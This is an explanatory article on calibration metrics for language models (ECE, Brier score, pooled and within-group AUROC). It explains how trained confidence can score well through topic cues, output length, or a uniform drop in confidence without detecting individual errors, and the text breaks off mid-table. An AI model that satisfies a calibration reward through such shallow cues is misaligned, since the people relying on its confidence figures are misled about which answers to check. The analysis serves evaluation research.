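# Testing whether a language model's calibration has really improved

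## What calibration is, and what can pass for it

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a set of predictions matches the share of them that turn out right. Statisticians have worked on it for decades, and Glenn Brier published the Brier score in a meteorology journal in 1950. Calibration now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They answer almost anything, and they cite invented court cases in the same assured tone as real ones. A reliable confidence figure would let readers see which answers to check.

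Researchers can train models to give better-calibrated confidence estimates, and the usual scores do improve. It is much harder to establish whether this training has made a model better at recognising its own errors, because several simpler changes improve the same scores.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer 80% confidence. If 80 of the answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which 20 answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

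Discrimination means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The model that gives every answer 80% confidence has none, however many of its answers are right. A second model might also get 80 out of 100 answers right, but give 96% confidence to 75 of the 100, of which 72 are right, and 32% to the other 25, of which 8 are right. Both models would be perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 80%. But rechecking the second model's 25 low-confidence answers would find 17 of its 20 errors, while rechecking 25 of the first model's answers at random would find about five.

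Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A model that gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones separates them perfectly, but the answers it gives 90% are never correct. Papers therefore tend to report both a calibration score, usually expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), and a ranking score called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

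Researchers usually get a model's confidence from one of two sources. Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model writes out with its answer, as in "I am 80% sure". Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which researchers read from its output layer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that, for the same model, one can be well calibrated and the other poorly calibrated. A claim about "the model's calibration" therefore means little until one knows which of them the researchers measured. Stated confidence is more important in practice because people who use a chatbot, and any software that acts on its answers, receive only the text. But stated confidence shifts with the phrasing of the request, and it depends both on whether the model holds any information about its own uncertainty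 and on whether it puts that information into words accurately.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the calibration error of the token probabilities rose by about 13.

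Calibration training tries to make a model's confidence match its correctness, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewards the match. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scheme, in which the model earns a point for a right answer and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%, so over many questions the reward favours stated confidence close to the model's actual success rate.

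### Four explanations of a better score

Such a reward doesn't specify how the model should arrive at the right figure, so a better calibration score could have at least four causes.

People hope that a model's calibration improves because the model has learned to detect its own errors. A translator does this when she rereads her draft and marks a sentence that doesn't make sense, and she can do it whatever the text is about. A model that detected its errors this way would keep much of its gain on new topics. It would still fail on questions where it holds a firm false belief, just as the translator wouldn't notice a mistake in a word she has always misunderstood. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) suspect that no training can fully remove this limit, because a false belief absorbed from text can produce the same internal signal as a true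 one.

Some evidence suggests that models have a signal of this kind to work with. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a trained model gave most of its wrong answers a confidence of 50% or less, and that the underlying signal existed before the training. But the training also lowered the model's confidence in its correct answers, so the count of low-confidence errors alone cannot rule out a general drop in confidence.

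The model may instead have learned which topics it does well on. Suppose a regular at a pub quiz knows that he gets nine in ten football questions right and four in ten opera questions. He gives his confidence as 90% and 40%, and over a season those figures hold. But he also says 90% on the football questions he gets wrong. His figures fail in a chess round, where he has no record to go by, and in a football round set by a specialist. Yax and colleagues compare this knowledge to that of an outside observer, who can learn to predict someone's performance from examples without access to what the person is thinking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) distinguishes difficulty, which is a property of the question, from correctness, which is a property of one attempt. If a model tries the same question twice and succeeds once, knowledge of the topic gives it no reason to assign different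 confidence to the two attempts.

A model may also appear better calibrated because it has lowered all its confidence estimates. Someone who says he is 80% sure of every answer, but is right only 60% of the time, can correct his overconfidence by saying 60% instead. He needs to know only his average accuracy, and the correction works only while that average stays the same. An estimate of 60% is too low for easier questions and too high for harder ones. Forecasting theorists have long distrusted calibration scores for this reason. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, observe that a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as he likes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that randomised strategies achieve calibration over a long series with no knowledge of the process they forecast.

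Wang and colleagues trained a model whose calibration error fell while its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model had shifted its confidence among a few values it used often. When they moved it from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Finally, the model may have learned to hedge on questions that sound difficult, whether or not it is likely to get them wrong. A trainee in an accounts office notices that her memos draw fewer complaints if she writes "this may need checking" whenever the subject sounds technical. Technical memos do contain more mistakes, so her caution looks well judged. But she leaves out the warning when a plainly worded question contains a trap, and adds it to a routine definition in legal language that she has right. *An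 Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that stated confidence "may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) found that the internal confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" is fairly stable within one task but drifts between tasks. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a given phrase also shifts when the questions change, following the model's overall accuracy.

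A single model may well do several of these things at once, and all of them have some value. If a model is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 60% is more useful than one of 80%. Lower confidence on the model's weak subjects is also useful, as long as the questions keep coming from the same source. But it is a mistake to treat the improved score as evidence that the model can detect its own errors, and then to rely on it for questions from a different source.

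### Shallow cues

Topic knowledge and a cautious manner both depend on shallow cues, which are features that go with success on some questions without showing whether a particular answer is right. The obvious cue is topic, and a closely related one is apparent difficulty, or how hard a question looks to anyone who reads it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) controls for apparent difficulty by asking the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. If the model's confidence in its own answer predicts whether that answer is right no better than its estimate for other people does, there is little reason to call that confidence self-knowledge.

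Output length can be a strong cue to whether a model's answer is right. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used length alone to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, where output length tracks the difficulty of the problem, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Length was also the signal that lost the most predictive power when Althoubi applied it to other benchmarks. Phrasing can predict correctness simply because it correlates with length. A count of words like "maybe" and "wait" reached an AUROC of 0.81 for one model, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once Althoubi removed the part that length explained. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that if the confidence measure and the grader are both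 biased by length, the AUROC is systematically wrong. It suggests that vocabulary and writing style may cause similar errors when one model grades another.

Models tend to get well-known facts right, so a famous name is often a sign that an answer is correct, but it can also be a strong sign of error. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked for film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT was wrong, it named something better known than the true answer in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. Wrong answers also generally received higher token probability when they were more popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was,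 while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

A model working as an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding a product in a web shop. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) explains that the agent's confidence at a given step can be higher on successful attempts because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or merely because the episode is near its end. In two of the paper's three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar effect in dialogues, where changes in one model's stated confidence were mostly due to the number of turns, not to evidence.

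A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and the models were up to 26% more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own. The answer's wording, and therefore its correctness, was the same in both cases, although a little of the extra confidence could be defended because a competent model's answers are mostly right.

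Output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single answer, is a hard signal to classify. It is more specific to the question than topic or length, but it can be just as high when the model keeps giving a wrong answer as when it keeps giving the right one. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training material, but followed output consistency on questions farther away.

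### Held-out, shifted and adversarial tests

To find out which explanation applies, researchers test the trained model on new questions. A held-out test uses questions that were not in the training data but come from the same kind of material. A shifted test uses questions that differ from the training material in topic, difficulty, format or task. An adversarial test uses questions chosen or written so that a particular cue is misleading, for instance by including a famous but incorrect name among the options.

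The quiz regular easily passes a held-out test because next week's football questions resemble last week's, but a round on chess may expose him. The man who says 60% to everything could still pass the chess round if he gets about six in ten right, so a change of topic will expose him only if his accuracy changes too. The trainee may do well in another office where technical subjects also lead to mistakes. Testing what her caution depends on requires plainly worded questions that are easy to get wrong. Questions from a new category may also not differ much from the training questions. Yax and colleagues kept whole categories out of training, but their arithmetic categories were so alike that the test questions still closely resembled the training material.

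### Relying on an answer or handing it to a human

These distinctions matter when someone must decide what to do with an answer. Suppose an insurer lets a model reply to customers but sends every answer below 80% confidence to its staff. With the constant model described earlier, every answer goes to customers, including the 20 wrong ones. With the discriminating model, staff receive 25 answers and only three errors reach customers. A model that bases its confidence on the topic might send staff every answer about flood damage, right or wrong, while its mistakes about car insurance reach customers with high confidence attached. When the insurer launches a new product, the confidence figure is based on a record that no longer applies, and the insurer can't tell this from the figure.

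Agents must decide at every step whether to carry on, abstain or call a human. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that errors also spread, because one component's overconfident mistake becomes the next component's input. A cut-off that works in one setting may fail in another even if the ranking holds up. Althoubi fitted a predictor of correctness to one family of models and applied it to another. The ranking mostly held up, but in the worst reported case the calibration error was 0.343, against 0.097 for a predictor fitted to the second family itself. An 80% cut-off chosen on the first family would then let through a quite different share of errors on the second.

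People may overtrust a precise confidence number even when the model's calibration is good on average, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. A customer who reads "80%" beside a reply about her flood claim will take it as a judgement of that reply, but it may only be the model's usual success rate on questions about floods.

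## What calibration scores can and cannot show

Most studies of calibration rely on expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. All three scores need only a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right, and most benchmarks already supply the verdict. Model developers still rarely publish these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The earlier technical report for GPT-4 had included some.

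An invented example helps to compare the three scores (all its figures are the author's arithmetic). A test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. Three models take it, and each gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, which makes 600 right answers out of 1,000. They differ only in their confidence:

- Model A gives every answer 60%, like the man who corrects his overconfidence by quoting his average.
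- Model B gives every easy question 90% and every hard one 30%, as the quiz regular does with football and opera.
- Model C makes distinctions among the easy questions and among the hard ones. It gives 95% to 400 easy answers (380 right), 70% to the other 100 easy answers (70 right), 90% to 100 hard answers (90 right) and 15% to the remaining 400 hard answers (60 right).

### Expected calibration error

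To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that each cover a tenth of the scale. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

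Model A's answers all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Models B and C also have an ECE of 0, because their accuracy matches their confidence at every level they use. But C gives low confidence to 340 of its 400 errors, while A's confidence scores don't help identify which of its answers are wrong.

Real comparisons that rely on ECE alone can go wrong in a similar way. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several sources of confidence for the open model Qwen3-32B, averaging over four text-classification datasets. Random confidence values had a better ECE (0.223) than the model's stated confidence (0.235) or its token probability (0.283). But their AUROC was worse, at 0.482, compared with 0.661 for stated confidence and 0.623 for token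 probability.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $c$. The penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

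$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model's confidence does not affect the term $p(1-p)$. The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c=p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. On one of the hard questions, where $p$ is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 30%, 0.30 at 60% and 0.57 at 90%.

Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability $p$ always minimizes its average. The Brier score is proper, so it can also serve as a training reward. Some natural alternatives are not proper, such as the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Its average is lowest at a confidence of 0 when $p$ is below one half and at a confidence of 1 when $p$ is above, so training on it would push a model towards claiming certainty.

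But the best confidence a model can give depends on which questions it can tell apart. If it can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones, its best confidence is 90% on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones, which is what B gives. A proper score therefore rewards honest reporting of whatever information the model has, even if that information is only a shallow cue.

The Brier scores of the three models are 0.24, 0.15 and 0.10. To see where the differences come from, group the answers by confidence level. In group $k$, with confidence $c_k$ and a share $o_k$ of right answers, the same algebra gives an average penalty of $(c_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over all groups, with $\bar o$ for the overall accuracy, gives

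$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is 0 for all three models. The uncertainty term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three, and no choice of confidence affects it. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy. It is 0 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.14 for C, and subtracting it from 0.24 gives each model's score. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 proof that every proper loss splits similarly into a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the confidence levels sort the answers.

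The uncertainty part of the Brier score depends on accuracy, so a model's score can improve just because it answers more questions correctly. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time would score 0.09, slightly better than C, although its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If training also changed the accuracy, a before-and-after comparison of Brier scores is hard to interpret unless the researchers report the parts of the score separately.

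Resolution also doesn't show what the model used to sort its answers. All of B's resolution comes from the difference between easy and hard questions. Within its 30% group, some answers were likely to be right and others almost certainly wrong, but B gives them the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the resulting error grouping loss. Measured against C's finer sorting, B's grouping loss is 0.05, which is the whole difference between their Brier scores. For a real model, nobody knows the true probability that each answer is right, so researchers can only establish a lower bound on grouping loss by splitting the answers into subgroups. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for language models and reports substantial grouping loss both with subgroups chosen by hand and with subgroups found by a decision tree.

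### Pooled and within-group AUROC

AUROC compares the confidence of a right answer, $c^+$, with that of a wrong one, $c^-$, over all possible pairs:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+=c^-)$$

In the example there are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. Model A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B ranks the right answer higher in the 157,500 pairs that match a right answer to an easy question with a wrong answer to a hard one. It ties in the 75,000 pairs where both questions are easy or both are hard, and ranks the wrong answer higher in the remaining 7,500. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 195,000 / 240,000, or 0.81.

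*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Model B's AUROC of 0.81 is within that range, even though B can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when the two questions are of the same kind. The published results may well reflect more knowledge than B has, but a score like B's doesn't establish that.

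One can find out by computing AUROC separately within each group:

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, easy only | AUROC, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

C leads B by only 0.09 on all questions together, but by 0.22 on the easy questions and 0.29 on the hard ones.

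Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula behind this:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same group. For B, $\lambda$ is 0.31, the within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 0.95. Bulut makes each group a single mathematics problem that the model attempts several times. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its within-group AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a study records only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is 0 and the AUROC contains no information about whether the score can separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

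Bulut applied this to the claim that a model's internal state predicts success after the first few words of reasoning. A close reconstruction of one published result reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496, no better than chance. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873. Bulut's own experiments used two small models, and he doesn't claim that internal states never carry information about a particular attempt. A later check designed to find such information found a little, mostly in three problems that the model seldom failed.

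*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader comparison of four certainty measures based on token probabilities, using five models, two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of science questions. For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. Performance on the second task varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance there on all four measures, while one of the Gemma models did comparatively well on both tasks. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, and the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

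Repeated attempts at each question don't help if researchers then pool them. AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. With 100 questions, ten attempts at each and half of them right, only 1% of those pairs come from the same question (author's arithmetic). Even if the ranking within questions improved from chance to perfect, the pooled AUROC would rise by just 0.005. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that on mixed data, a method that does worse than another on each part can still have the higher pooled AUROC.

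A within-group AUROC above 0.5 doesn't prove that a model can detect its errors, because it rules out only cues that are the same throughout the group. For example, the 100 hard answers to which C gives 90% might all concern one subtopic on which C is usually right. Comparing attempts at a single question removes every cue in the question, but not cues in the response, such as its length. It also requires many more model runs and excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

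### Reversing the cue

Now suppose the models are tested on new questions whose apparent difficulty is misleading. They answer only 30% of the 500 easy-looking questions correctly, but 90% of the 500 hard-looking ones. Model B still bases its confidence on how hard a question looks, so its confidence is 60 points too high on the easy-looking questions and 60 points too low on the hard-looking ones. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.60 and its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.51. Its AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.19, which means it now usually gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

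Model A's overall accuracy is still 60% and its ECE is still 0, so it passes a test that B fails badly, although it has less information than B about its own answers. The figures so far don't determine how C would do. If C's confidence was based on detecting flaws in particular answers, much of its discrimination should remain, but if it was based on a more detailed set of surface features, C could fail as B does.

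Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove the same point with a smaller case. A model gives scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, and each score is exactly the probability that the answer is right. On new material, answers with a score of 1/4 are right three times in four, and those with 3/4 are right one time in four. The calibration error goes from 0 to 1/2. Accuracy stays at one half and the distribution of scores doesn't change, so one has to check which answers were right to detect the failure.

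Complete reversals are probably rare outside constructed tests, but a cue can stop working altogether. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), three confidence signals read from a model's first token had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on the question sets MedQA and MMLU-Pro, but 0.45 to 0.47 on the harder medical set MedXpertQA. Of five attempts to correct the signal, the best raised AUROC by 0.001. Inverting the ranking didn't help either, because the AUROCs were already close to 0.5, the level expected by chance.

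AUROC can miss changes in calibration that ECE can detect because, as Afrin and Shihab show, it doesn't change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the answers. They tested models that grade other models' answers and found that better Brier scores didn't guarantee better decisions. With a fixed rule that accepted answers at 50% confidence or more, one recalibration method raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed many scores below the cut-off, reducing the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

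No single score or test is therefore enough to show that a model has learned to recognise its errors. Neither model A nor model B has learned this, but A gets a good ECE even on the reversed questions, and B does well on pooled AUROC and the Brier score as long as the cue predicts which answers are correct. A convincing result needs both good calibration and good within-group discrimination on questions where the obvious cues don't predict correctness.

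### Bins and small samples

The example also assumed that the observed accuracies match the true probabilities exactly. In a real test they differ by chance, and these chance gaps cannot cancel out across bins because ECE takes the absolute value of each one. If A and C were tested on 100 questions in the same proportions, ECE computed level by level would average about 0.04 for A and 0.05 for C, although both are perfectly calibrated (author's arithmetic). C's ECE is slightly higher only because its answers are spread over more confidence levels. For the same reason, training that leaves a model with fewer confidence values can lower its measured ECE a little without improving its calibration.

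Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers with a known true calibration error and the same spread of confidence as real image-recognition models. The usual method, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased when the classifier was perfectly calibrated. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidence, a test of fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect only a miscalibration above 10%, and detecting one of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. The exact thresholds will differ for language models, which tend to repeat a few high confidence values. Still, a drop in ECE from 0.05 to 0.03 on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that calibration has improved.

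The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared which of three methods they would choose for each of ten image models under different estimates of calibration error. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three models, and an alternative they proposed did so for seven. The alternative puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and used them to derive the number of bins that keeps the bias smallest.

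Bins that are too wide hide calibration errors. On the reversed questions, B's average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so putting all its answers into a single bin would give an ECE of 0 instead of 0.60.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without using bins. They use some of the answers to fit a rule for improving the model's confidence values, then measure how much the rule lowers the loss on the other answers. If no rule lowers the loss, there is no evidence of miscalibration. On average, the estimate is never above the true calibration error, so it is useful alongside binned ECE, which tends to be too high. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest case.

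Afrin and Shihab had only 24 answers in each of their tests. They used the Brier score as their main measure and ECE as a secondary one, which they interpreted only in aggregate. They did this partly because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can score well on ECE if that confidence matches its average accuracy.

### Where researchers read the token probability

A token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer, even though it looks more objective than a number the model writes down. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tests how much this matters. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset with roughly 700 to 1,200 answers each. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether it was correct fixed, and computed the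 probability of the same words in different contexts. In one context, the answer followed the question alone. In another, it appeared where the model had originally written it, after a prompt that asked for a short best guess and the probability that it was right.

Token probability averaged 0.149 in the first of these contexts and 0.732 in the second, and its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked clearly better than token probability in the first context and somewhat worse in the second, although the model, the answers and the verdicts were identical.

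The averages, 0.309 and 0.308, hide the effect on ECE. Token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Which context looked better calibrated therefore depended on the model's accuracy. Changing the context shifted the ECE difference between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the difference's typical size of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this reversed which of the two looked better calibrated, and confidence intervals supported the reversal each time. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

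Most of the change came from the instruction to reply with a short guess. Adding it raised the AUROC of token probability by 0.11 to 0.17, depending on the order in which Kim and Kang edited the prompt. Adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by at most about 0.03. A paper therefore needs to report more about its prompt than whether it asked for confidence. If a study measures token probabilities under one prompt before training and another afterwards, the effect of changing the prompt can be mistaken for an effect of the training.

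The choice of which answer to score also matters. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own answer, but still judged correctness by the model's answer. With the original prompt, the average token probability dropped from 0.732 to 0.273, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer was naturally more probable when the model had just given the same answer or a similar one. This measure uses the answer key, which isn't available when a model is in use, so the higher AUROC is no evidence that the model recognises its errors.

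The effect of the grading rule depended on the context. On 15 of the combinations, Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule, which accepted an answer that contained the reference or was contained in it, to an exact match, and accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. The switch changed the ECE difference between the two sources of confidence by 0.181 when they read token probabilities after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. The choice of bins mattered much less with samples of this size. With anything from 5 to 50 bins, the better-calibrated source changed between contexts in the same number of combinations.

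### How researchers ask for confidence

Measuring stated confidence has its own problems, because the scores can change with the prompt. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B either for one answer with a confidence or for its two most likely answers with a confidence for each, and scored only the top answer in both cases. Asking for two answers improved AUROC from 0.661 to 0.689 and ECE from 0.235 to 0.202 without any training.

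A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer being rated is worded. Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to trivia questions in two accepted spellings, and stated confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the dataset's preferred spelling. Across all four datasets, confidence was 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones, about half that difference.

Some replies contain no readable confidence value, so researchers must decide how to handle them. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, only 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies included the required label. If the unreadable replies differ from the rest, leaving them out distorts every score. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 18.8% of correct replies had no readable confidence value, against 10.1% of incorrect ones. Afrin and Shihab gave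 malformed replies a neutral 0.5 and found that excluding them led to the same conclusions. Their failure rate varied between 2% and 11% when they reworded the request without changing its meaning.

### Ties between round numbers

When models do give a number for their confidence, they use only a few values. On SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences, Qwen3-32B used eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues found similar clustering on three other datasets and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The clustering was more extreme for the models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation*. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but only the 3 to 13% of answers below the maximum confidence contributed to the ranking. The rest all had the same confidence, which gave a user no reason to check one before another.

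Ties can also distort scores that depend on a cut-off. One such score is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects the least confident ones first. It summarises how useful the confidence is for deciding which answers to reject. With only a few confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and researchers must choose how to connect them. If they use sloping lines, they assume that accuracy rises gradually as the system rejects more answers within a tied group. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy once the system has rejected everything, so the last line climbs towards 100% across the most confident group, even though the answers in that group are tied and their confidence can't be used to pick out the errors.

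Merdjanovska and colleagues scored five sources of confidence twice, once with sloping lines between the real cut-offs and once with steps, which give no credit between them. Consistency sampling, which measures how often four of the model's answers to the same question agree, came first with sloping lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683. Token probability, which has hardly any ties, scored 0.723 either way. The researchers recommend steps, which seems right for a system with a fixed cut-off. Steps are a little harsh where users could reject some of the tied answers at random. For a related curve, Kim and Kang average over random orders instead.

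Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to break the ties. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to each digit it could have written in each position, and averaging over those digits by probability gives a finer value. On the four datasets this produced at least 630 different values, compared with at most 12 for the plain numbers. To reach 98% accuracy on SST-2, a system using the plain numbers had to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower cut-off rejected 23.6%, which was too few. With the finer values it had to reject only 28.1%. But the finer values hardly improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones or the calibration error. Across the four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234.

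## Testing trained models on held-out and shifted questions

Studies of calibration training usually test the model on questions from the same source as the training data and on questions from other sources. The two sets of scores often differ, and how they differ is some evidence of what the model has learned.

### CalibratedMath

In an early study of this kind, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to write its confidence after each answer. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, contains 21 kinds of arithmetic task, such as subtraction, rounding and finding remainders. Most tasks come at several levels of difficulty, which depend on the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

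GPT-3 was trained on tasks that involve addition and subtraction, then tested on two other groups of tasks. The Multiply-divide tasks are somewhat harder for GPT-3 than the training tasks. The Multi-answer questions, which have many right answers (such as naming any prime number below 100), are much easier for it, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training tasks. A model that had only learned to give its average training accuracy as its confidence would be far too underconfident on the Multi-answer questions.

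Lin and colleagues set the target confidence for every question of a given type to GPT-3's accuracy on that type, so the training labels contained no information about individual answers. They acknowledge that this could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to behave like model B in the earlier example, which gives the same confidence to all questions of a kind. After about 2,700 examples, further training brought GPT-3's confidence closer to the labels but no closer to the actual outcomes, so they stopped there.

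They compared the result with two kinds of token probability and with the constant confidence that gave the best Brier score on the training tasks. They measured calibration error with a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
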